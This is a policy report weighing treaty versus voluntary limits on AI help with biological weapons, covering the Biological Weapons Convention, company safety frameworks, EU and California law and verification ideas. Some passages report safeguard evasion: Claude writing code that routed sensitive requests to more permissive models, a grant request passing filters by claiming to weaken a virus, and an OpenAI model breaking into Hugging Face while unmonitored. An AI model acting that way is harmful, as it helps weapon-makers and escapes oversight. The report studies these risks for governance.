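# Limits on AI-Enabled Biological Weapons: Binding Treaty or Voluntary Commitments?

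## What would a red line on AI and biology forbid, and which rules exist now?

Governments, scientists and AI companies mostly agree that AI should not help anyone make a biological weapon, but they disagree about how to prevent it. Some want a binding treaty, while others think company pledges and national laws can be enough and can take effect sooner.

A biological weapon deliberately spreads disease or poison using a bacterium, a virus or a toxin produced by a living thing. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans such weapons. Its drafters were not thinking about software, and for decades there was no need to, but AI models can now help with a good deal of laboratory science. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that, in tests, its 2025 Claude models fell well short of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biology.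 The company can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

A red line on AI is a specific use, behaviour or capability that states or companies agree must never be permitted. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal to governments, helped to spread the phrase. A binding agreement creates obligations under international law for the states that join it, while a voluntary commitment is a public pledge that no court or treaty body can enforce. A binding rule is not necessarily enforceable either, because breaches must come to light and someone must be able to impose consequences. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) binds its members but has no verification system to check whether they comply.

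### Four prohibitions under one name

The narrowest of four possible red lines would forbid using AI to make a weapon, without restricting the technology itself. A rule on release would stop developers from offering the public a model that gives a weapon-maker serious help, at least until safeguards are in place. A rule on development would stop anyone from building such a model, even for internal use. This would be the most demanding of the four, because the biological skills that make a model dangerous are largely the same ones that make it useful for vaccines. A rule on supply would forbid passing the model on, whether by selling a foreign weapons programme access to it or by releasing it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. After an open-weight release, the developer can neither withdraw the model nor control its use.

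The kind of model matters too. General-purpose models such as Claude or ChatGPT answer questions, write code and plan work in any field. The main worry about them is that more people might become able to attempt something that used to take years of training. Biological design tools are AI models trained mainly on biological data to predict or design molecules, genes or organisms. A novice gets little out of one, but an expert might use it to do something no expert could do before. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* quotes OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on both dangers: people with minimal expertise recreating biological threats, and highly skilled people getting help with weapons.

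Chatbots and biological design tools are increasingly used together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining them may create capabilities that do not show up when evaluators test either one alone. A red line that covered only chatbots or only design tools would also miss any such capabilities.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention already bans

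Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. Because the article defines what is forbidden by purpose rather than by a list of organisms, it also covers new pathogens, including any that somebody designs with an AI model for hostile use.

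Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention applies a purpose test. Most biological research and equipment has both peaceful and harmful uses, so the test permits nearly everything unless the purpose is hostile. An AI model is neither a biological agent nor a toxin, and Article I does not limit what a model may be able to do or prohibit training one that could help someone make a weapon. A state that trained a model for its own biological weapons programme would be in breach because of the programme, not because it trained the model.

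Article III comes closest to a rule on supply. It forbids members from transferring the banned items to anyone, and from assisting, encouraging or inducing any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them. Knowingly giving a capable model to a foreign weapons programme looks like assistance on a plain reading. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is much harder to bring under the article, since the publisher does not intend to help a weapons programme and the clause on assistance does not mention private individuals as recipients.

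The Biological Weapons Convention binds only states, but Article IV obliges each member to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. A company or individual that helps make a weapon therefore breaks national law rather than the treaty. Article IV leaves the choice of measures to each state. A government could reasonably cite it as grounds for regulating AI models, but few have chosen to regulate them.

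### What the companies have promised

Limits on capability exist mainly in the companies' own documents. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to set its own thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, publish them in a safety framework, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

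Three frameworks matter most here: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July 2026 version; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in its second version, from April 2025; and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models and was last revised in April 2026.

| Framework | What triggers action, and what follows | Who judges | Who can change the rule |
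|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon with catastrophic potential: filters, vetted access, security controls. Standing in for scarce top specialists on a novel weapon: the same protections over a wider range of uses | Chief executive and an internal safety officer | The board, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
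| OpenAI | "High", meaningful help to novices with known threats: safeguards before release. "Critical", enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or doing the whole job without a human: development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | OpenAI |
| Google | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds a risk of significant harm (tracked level) or severe harm (critical level): a review of remaining risk before outside release, with a formal safety case at the critical level | An internal governance body | Google |

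All three companies can change their rules without outside approval. OpenAI's Critical level is the only biological threshold that calls for a halt to development, and its future is uncertain. OpenAI said in August 2026 that the framework no longer fits the systems it is building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

It is harder to establish whether the companies keep their promises than what they promised. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published policies, while twenty companies had signed in Seoul. METR made the comparison before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. It compared only the texts of the policies, which don't show whether companies follow them.

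The most detailed record of shortfalls is Anthropic's account of its own (Anthropic 2026). In its policy change log, the company lists several ways it missed the letter of the policy's first version. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal, which seems fair. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, which it could do only because it writes the rule it follows. The current policy provides for a roughly annual outside review, but that review covers only procedure, not whether the safety judgements were right.

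### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest in turning such promises into legal duties. Its AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models and places the heaviest duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model's training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A 2025 code of practice explains how to meet these duties and requires every signatory to examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. Signing the code is optional, but the Act's duties still apply to providers that decline to sign, including Meta.

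Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale in the EU, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even so, the Act contains no biological red line. The provider sets its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk it will accept, though the Commission can challenge its reasoning. The resulting minimum might be modest. METR (2025) drafted a sample framework, mainly from the EU code, and warned that it did not believe the document reduced risks to acceptable levels. The Act also exempts military and national-security uses, as well as research on models not yet on the market. Most specialised biological design tools probably fall outside its definition of a general-purpose model.

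California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. The state can enforce a developer's own framework by seeking up to $1 million per violation. The developer may still change the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

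OpenAI responded to both laws with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it in May that the older *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation and included internal practices beyond what the law requires. Those extra practices presumably remain voluntary.

### What one company's safeguards caught and missed

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report is the best public evidence of how a voluntary system works in practice. It describes five cases of biological work that could support weapons development, and Anthropic believes no private company had disclosed such evidence before. The users were working scientists, some on state-supported programmes, who used resellers or disguised connections to reach Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. None of them stated an intent to harm anyone, and Anthropic does not claim that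 they had one. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate.

The filters worked in the areas Anthropic had targeted. They blocked a request for help with a grant application for research, planned at a military institute, on making a virus spread more easily and better evade immunity. In another case, the filters left a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals with only Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help.

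The filters did much less in other cases. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the blocked application, the platform's operator regained access within days and adapted the service to send sensitive requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this after being told that the task was to reduce excessive refusals. A customer of a different reseller used a stronger model to draft a whole grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two projects on toxins also went ahead largely unimpeded. This was by design, because Anthropic had built the filters to keep novices away from known weapons.

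Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably detect intent in expert dual-use work, and that such capabilities can be offered safely only to vetted users. It did not present the cases as a sign of imminent attack. Its review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. All of this is the company's own account, which omits the names of institutions and countries, and outsiders cannot check it. Article I's prohibition also depends on purpose, which is seldom clear from the text of a request.

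### How well do voluntary rules hold up?

Their defenders have a good case on speed. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, nearly three years before the EU could fine a developer of general-purpose models. Between February and July 2026 it issued five versions, one of which revised the threshold for novel biological weapons. No treaty conference works at that pace, and a capability limit fixed by treaty in 2023 would describe models that hardly anyone now uses. Companies also know things that governments do not, because they run the tests and see the users. The threat report is a fair example of what they can learn this way. They also pool some of this knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sets out the available safeguards for the whole industry.

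Pledges can also lead a company to delay its own work. In August 2026, Constantin reported, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold after concluding that a coming model might have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattack. The same framework and the same decision-makers cover biological risks. But the episode also complicates the case for voluntary pledges. Another OpenAI model had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while OpenAI's monitoring was not running on it because the company had underestimated what it could do. Outsiders also cannot be sure who does the checking. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

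Competition is the more serious weakness, as the companies' own statements show. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the release of a model past a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace. Google may count a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason why releasing its own model adds little risk. That reasoning is sound for one company, but if every company follows it, the one with the weakest safeguards sets the standard. OpenAI has recently called for rules shared across laboratories on similar grounds, according to *OpenAI proposes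 shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post.

Some developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised nothing in Seoul. Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with Alibaba of covertly using Claude's answers on a huge scale to train another model, and it warns that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way. These cases, along with the platform that redirected sensitive requests to more permissive models, suggest that any one company's pledge offers limited protection, however sincerely the company keeps it.

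Anthropic's own policy concludes that outside bodies should probably decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough, with countries harmonising their standards if they do this through national law. This is an argument for rules that bind every developer, but it does not call for a treaty. National laws could in principle bind them all if enough countries passed similar ones. Current laws do not cover a developer with no business in Europe or California, or a defence ministry training a model for its own use.

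## Can the Biological Weapons Convention carry an enforceable limit on AI?

The Biological Weapons Convention binds nearly every state, including the armed forces and the defence ministries that European and Californian law leave out. Its members could add to it at the Review Conference due in 2027, so it is the obvious place for a binding limit on AI. It could not currently enforce one, because it has no inspectors and its complaints go to the UN Security Council, where five states hold a veto. Members have negotiated for four years over how to strengthen the Convention, and they had still not agreed when the last week of talks opened on 7 December 2026.

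### What a member can do about a suspected breach

A member that suspects another of cheating starts with Article V, under which members agree to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem. That member can raise the matter privately or ask for a formal meeting open to all members. The accused state must take part in consultations but does not have to admit inspectors.

If talks fail, Article VI lets a member state submit a complaint, with whatever evidence it has, to the United Nations Security Council. Members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto an investigation, including one into their own conduct or an ally's.

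Only one complaint under the convention has reached a vote in the UN Security Council. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories, which both denied. A formal meeting under Article V ended without agreement, and Russia then asked the Council to set up a commission of inquiry. Only Russia and China voted for it. The other three permanent members voted against and the remaining ten members abstained, so the proposal would have failed even without a veto. No neutral body examined the evidence, so neither side had much reason to change its mind.

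A complaint about AI would probably be harder to prove. The accuser would have to show what a model on another government's computers could do and what its owners wanted it for.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

Members tried to fill this gap in the 1990s. A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated a protocol, an additional treaty that BWC members could join. The draft would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities and accept visits to them, and a new organisation would have investigated suspected breaches.

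The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the protocol would neither make compliance easier to verify nor deter a country determined to cheat. He also said that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk, and that no redrafting could fix these faults. The United States was also worried about the effect on its export controls. Most of its allies were willing to continue, but the group worked by consensus, so the talks stopped.

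Part of the American case still has support among specialists. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some now think true verification may be impossible, since the equipment and processes that make a medicine can also make a weapon. An inspector may see everything in a building and still not know what it is for. Those who favour inspections can answer that a cheat who has to maintain a cover story for inspectors faces more risk than one who is never inspected. Both points have some force, which may be why the argument has lasted a quarter of a century.

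### Four years in the Working Group

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference set up the Working Group. Its mandate, which the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces, is to develop measures to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally-binding measures". It has seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance
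- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- help for states that suffer a biological attack
- organisation and finance

The conference also asked for recommendations on two permanent mechanisms. One would review scientific developments and advise members on them. The other would support cooperation under Article X, which gives members a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries care about the cooperation mechanism at least as much as the scientific one, and delegates have kept the texts on the two mechanisms closely parallel.

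The Working Group decides by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. Some delegations defend the rule as the foundation of multilateral diplomacy, while others object that it gives every state a veto, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), one of Richard Guthrie's reports from the meetings. The argument now extends to the new mechanisms. If they too must work by consensus, a single government might be able to keep an unwelcome finding about AI out of a scientific report. At a workshop held by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, speakers with experience of other advisory bodies suggested recording dissenting views openly instead.

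States at the 2022 conference wanted the work finished by the end of 2025. That December the group adopted no final report, and delegates had agreed on only about half of the text, as CBW Events recorded. The annual meeting of states parties was supposed to act on the report the following week, but it lasted one day instead of the planned three because Russia blocked the agenda. Members scheduled three more one-week sessions for 2026.

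Those sessions went better. The share of the text agreed or provisionally agreed reached 75 per cent in February and 93.5 per cent at the end of August. These figures slightly overstate the progress because they count words, and delegates settled the easy wording first. The agreement is also conditional, since no state has to stand by its agreement to any paragraph if the report as a whole fails, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

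Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also raised objections in August. It questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the verification text and resisted letting the cooperation fund take money from donors that are not BWC members, such as the European Union.

The hardest dispute, over transfer controls, is decades old. Exporting countries want to decide for themselves whether a sale could contribute to a weapon, while some importing countries want a way to challenge refusals. In August the two sides agreed on a paragraph recalling what earlier Review Conferences had said, but part of it remained unresolved. The remaining gaps appear narrow but hard to close. According to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, delegates could not agree whether a new advisory group "may", "should" or "will" report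 on cooperation.

This dispute matters for AI because a ban on supplying dangerous models would be a transfer control. Several Review Conferences have said that members should not use Article III, which bans the transfer of weapons, to restrict the transfer of knowledge and technology for peaceful purposes. A country refused access to a capable biological model could cite that language with some justification, since most uses of such a model are peaceful.

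Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about December. But on his last day in Geneva that August, he warned delegates that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and four years of work might be lost. Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks after a failure. Some delegates have already raised the possibility of moving the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no cooperation article to argue over.

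The tenth and last session opened on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week so that the Review Conference could act on the report, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

### What the draft provides on AI and on verification

The October 2025 draft contains no limit on AI. Its recommendations on the seven topics do not name AI and refer instead to "emerging and converging technologies". States "are encouraged" to stay vigilant about these technologies, share their views and scan for early signs of misuse. One paragraph goes slightly further and refers to national measures "to prohibit and prevent" the deliberate misuse of biology arising from such technologies. But Article IV already requires those measures, and the paragraph covers only what states should take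 into account when they write them.

Delegates reworked much of the text in 2026. The group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by citing reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. According to Guthrie, the negotiations that followed dealt with reporting schedules, experts and funding. No delegation is on record as proposing a limit on AI models.

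The convention would address AI mainly through its proposed scientific mechanism. By August, the mechanism's design included a Review Group that would report to members every year, a smaller Reporting Committee, and temporary working groups on particular subjects. A working group on AI might find, for example, that a class of models now gives real help to weapon-makers, and sceptical governments would give that finding more weight than a company's own tests. The finding would not oblige developers to do anything. States would still need to agree on a rule, because the mechanism could not make one itself.

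Still, the advice could be useful. Governments that cannot agree on what AI models can do are unlikely to agree on what to forbid, and the BWC has no permanent body to advise them. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover risks from AI along with threats to agriculture and materiel.

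On verification, the October 2025 draft would create another working group, open to all members. It would develop "concrete compliance and verification measures", and its agenda would include:

- on-site and off-site checks
- mandatory declarations
- ways to investigate allegations quickly
- a possible new organisation

According to CBW Events, there was a clear consensus by February 2026 that the 2027 Review Conference should establish this group. In August, delegates settled nearly all the remaining wording on what the group may discuss. One of the difficult points was still whether its results could be legally binding.

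So if members adopt the report, it would start the design of a verification system. The new group would also work by consensus, and under the October draft it would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, expected in 2032. Meyer has since said that the Working Group may need to find ways for the 2027 conference to put parts of its decisions into effect immediately. Resources are also thin, and the draft would enlarge the treaty's secretariat from four people to seven.

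The draft also says that verification measures should be "clearly tied to specific obligations under the Convention". This less noticed sentence may matter more for AI than any of the above, because the BWC contains no obligation about what an AI model may be able to do. Inspectors working under that mandate could ask whether a laboratory was making a weapon, and perhaps whether a government had passed the laws that Article IV requires. They would have no grounds to test a model against a capability limit until members had agreed on one.

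### The American promise of an AI verification system

President Donald Trump surprised the treaty's specialists in September 2025 when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had resisted binding verification since 2001. Trump was now proposing it, or something like it, but the White House published no plan.

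More detail came on 15 December, at a lunchtime event in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, listed ways in which AI could help:

- improving the reports that members file each year as a confidence-building measure, and helping states to complete them
- flagging potentially problematic research
- monitoring supply chains
- detecting an attack early and tracing who was behind it
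- screening orders for synthetic DNA

He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures". At the end of his speech, he called for "new thinking" on verification but did not mention AI.

Fluegel, writing eleven days before that event, had urged members not to dwell on the technical content of the speech. He did not expect AI to solve verification, and he knew of no expert who thought it could do so alone. He thought the speech mattered as a political signal. The US government, which distrusts multilateral bodies, had taken an interest in this one, and Russia had called the idea "brilliant". He suggested offering Washington projects it might like, such as supplying American AI tools to poorer members for medical research and for their annual reports, before its interest faded.

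The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* is much less hopeful. Its author, who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, expected a serious offer to come with a working paper or at least a concept note, but neither appeared. The officials in Geneva gave an introductory account of current and possible uses of AI and avoided questions about how to keep AI-assisted verification trustworthy. The blog also notes that the offer took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, much of it hostile to the UN.

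The critic has been right on substance so far. But Fluegel's argument did not depend on the substance, so a fairer test is how the two governments behaved afterwards. Russia blocked the agenda of the states parties' meeting on the day of the American event. The United States has not opposed the proposed verification group outright, which gives the argument some support, but its question about "legally-binding" in August sounds much like its old position. If the speech did create an opening, members have made little use of it.

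### Checking the treaty with AI, and cheating with it

Everything on DiNanno's list uses AI to help carry out the treaty, and none of it would limit AI. A government could support all of those projects and still oppose any restriction on what its companies build. Using AI to help carry out the treaty requires data about laboratories, trade and disease, while limiting AI would require access to models and to the people who train them.

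AI has limits even as a tool for checking compliance. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, considers its use in monitoring laboratory activity, classifying goods for export control and handling the reports that states submit. Software suits these jobs because they involve far more material than officials can read. Finding a hidden weapons programme is harder because legitimate laboratories far outnumber covert ones. Suppose there were ten thousand legitimate laboratories and five covert ones, and a system caught four of the five while wrongly flagging one per cent of the legitimate ones. It would raise 104 alarms, of which 100 would be false. Somebody would then have to visit or question all 104 laboratories, and the BWC has no inspectors.

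The violator can use AI as well. A state hiding a programme could use a model to produce research records and declarations that match, work that once took many people, any of whom might have exposed it. If the state could obtain or imitate the detection system, it could also adjust its declarations until they raised no alarm. A system "that everyone can trust" would have to be open enough for suspicious governments to examine, but that openness would also help a cheat among them learn how to pass. Keeping some of the data or methods secret would help against cheats but would require everyone else to trust whoever ran the system. Neither Russia nor China seems likely to accept one that the United States ran alone.

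### Three ways to write a limit into the treaty

The quickest route is an agreed interpretation. A Review Conference can declare what members understand an existing article to mean, and under the general law of treaties, anyone who later interprets the article must take that agreement into account. The 1996 Review Conference set a good precedent. Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, and Iran proposed an amendment that year to add it. The amendment was not adopted, but the conference declared that any use would effectively violate Article I.

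The 2027 conference could do something similar for AI. It could declare, for example, that knowingly giving a capable model to a foreign weapons programme is assistance under Article III, or that the Article IV duty to prevent weapons activity includes suitable controls on AI developers. Such a declaration would apply to all members without ratification by their parliaments. However, it would need consensus, and it could only clarify duties that states already have. A ceiling on model capabilities would be a new duty, and a government that opposed it could fairly say it had never agreed to it.

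An amendment could create that duty. Under Article XI, any member may propose one, and it takes effect once a majority of members, now roughly 95 states, have accepted it. No single state can block it. But an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so the countries with the most advanced AI could stay out. Members have never amended the BWC. An amendment that only added a prohibition would also leave enforcement with the Security Council, as it is now.

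A protocol could do the most, because one instrument could contain the prohibition, the inspections and the consequences of a breach, and create an organisation to run them. It too would bind only the states that ratified it. Negotiating one inside the BWC would take a mandate agreed by consensus. The Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate still exists, since members never cancelled it and the Working Group's terms leave it untouched, but nobody has managed to restart those talks since 2001. The proposed verification group could help prepare a new protocol, but if it reports only in 2032 and governments then need a few years to ratify the result, inspections would be unlikely to begin before the mid-2030s.

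## What new agreements have been proposed, and could compliance be checked?

Inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention are unlikely before the mid-2030s, so people who want a binding limit on AI have also proposed agreements outside the convention. Most of these proposals cover AI in general and treat biological weapons as one danger among several. None has yet produced a rule, and most methods for checking compliance still need years of development.

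### What the UN's advisers recommended

The fullest UN plan is the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body brought together experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and it made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel to report on what AI can do and what risks it carries
- a twice-yearly policy dialogue between governments, companies and civil society
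- an exchange for technical standards
- a network of centres to train officials and researchers
- a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power and other basics
- a framework for sharing training data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest

None of these would forbid anything. The advisers' terms of reference required them to consider a stronger institution, but they did not recommend one. They wrote that the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also saw limits in the usual model, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, because they expected AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, to be cheap to build and easy to hide.

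They took one precedent for stricter rules from biology, the 1975 limits on gene-splicing, which matched containment to the estimated risk and in effect prohibited some experiments that nobody could be sure of containing. They cited restrictions on human cloning as the kind of "red line" that AI research may one day need. They thought some global mechanism might eventually become essential if regulation had to be enforceable. Their examples of what might justify starting work on one were uncontrollable AI, systems that nobody could trace to an owner, and signs of superintelligence. They did not include help with biological weapons, which is surprising because nearly every state has already banned the weapons themselves.

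### What states created

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly took up the first two recommendations in a weaker form. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up a scientific panel of 40 experts who publish one "non-prescriptive" report a year. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets annually for up to two days and ends with a summary by its co-chairs. The resolution limits both to the non-military domain, which excludes a state's weapons programme but presumably includes a terrorist's misuse of a commercial model.

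Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The panel presented a preliminary report that covered biosecurity among other risks. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

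The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises four areas where the Dialogue's co-chairs found emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the gap between richer and poorer countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None was a prohibition. Civil society groups had asked for red lines in the summary, including one on AI that enhances biological threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. But Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations beforehand, governments had been the only group to put building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

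The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of that session must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Those understandings could include a red line on biological weapons, but it would not be legally binding.

### The campaign for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* aims more directly at a binding rule. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign, which began in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. The individual signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the gene-editing pioneer Jennifer Doudna, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer also signed, but their companies did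 not. China's Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, signed as a company, but no national government has signed.

The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The campaign's roadmap envisaged only a step toward a treaty by that date, either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing ministers launching them. Any later treaty would rest on a clear list of prohibitions, verification that can be audited, and an independent body to oversee its implementation.

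The campaign also does not endorse any specific red line. It offers examples and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This has probably helped it collect signatures, since people who would argue over the wording can still agree that some limits should exist. Disagreements emerge when a group tries to write the rules. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) places biological threats in one of seven areas for red lines, but cautions that participants did not fully agree on the specific rules it lists.

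Events have fallen well behind the roadmap.

| What the campaign envisaged | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Willing countries promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies | G7 leaders discussed child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and AI infrastructure in June; Britain plans to raise AI safety at the G20 in 2027 |
| The UN panel publishes a brief on clear, verifiable red lines | The panel plans briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work |
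| States endorse initial red lines at India's AI summit in February | The campaign held a workshop there but reports no such endorsement |
| The July Dialogue lists agreed red lines in an outcome document | The co-chairs' four areas of agreement include no red line |
| A UN resolution or ministerial statement opens the way to treaty talks | No sign of either |

The closest thing to a government proposal came on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve science and medicine and be kept from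 "bad actors".

Biological misuse would fall under the last guardrail, but the announcement does not mention biological weapons or specify whether the compact would be binding. Burnham is mainly concerned that humans might lose control of AI, whereas someone making a weapon would be using a model that follows instructions. The independent checks could still matter for biology, because any limit on capabilities would need them.

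Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham's government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Slow progress at the G20 could therefore delay British rules too. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the effort needs the support of the United States and China.

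### One sample ban, worked through

One of the campaign's examples would prohibit the deployment of AI systems "that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". Few governments would object to that wording, but to enforce it they would have to decide what counts as facilitation, how to test for it, who runs the test and what happens when a model fails.

The word "facilitate" is too broad. A model that explains how vaccines work, like a library, gives a little help to anyone studying biology, including a weapon-maker. A workable rule would compare what someone can do with and without the model. It would also have to specify whether that person is a novice or an expert, as the companies' own thresholds do.

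*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that negotiators draw the boundary by first agreeing on which behaviour is clearly acceptable and which is clearly not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Its example is a model that refuses every request for help with biological weapons and never gives an "unauthorised user" detailed, actionable assistance. This standard is clearer, but someone must decide which vaccine researchers and defence laboratories are authorised. It might also miss cases like those in Anthropic's threat report, where scientists asked for help with research and stated no intent to harm anyone.

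Testing is harder still. Testers can give a model exam questions or hire experts to try to get past its safeguards. They can also run a trial in which one group of volunteers uses the model on a harmless stand-in task while another group has only the internet. The trial comes closest to measuring how much the model actually helps, but it is slow, and its result may not hold for more skilled users or the next version of the model. Passing any of these tests means only that the testers did not find that the model gave serious help.

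The OECD essay concludes that developers of many current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will not cross a given red line, partly because people keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. It would still put the burden of proof on developers, much as nuclear regulators do with power stations. Applied literally, that rule would keep many of today's models off the market, which governments that endorse the principle may not want. They could settle for a lower standard, such as requiring that experts find no serious help with biological weapons after a fixed amount of testing, but the red line would then depend partly on the testers' skill.

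The tests are also sensitive, because good questions hint at what a weapon-maker needs to know and a model that fails may produce dangerous answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a partial solution called a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. A tester could run its questions on a developer's model there without either side seeing the other's secrets, and only the score would be released. The method could also confirm that the tested model is the one in use. But existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and a government whose company failed would have to accept a result based on questions it could not read.

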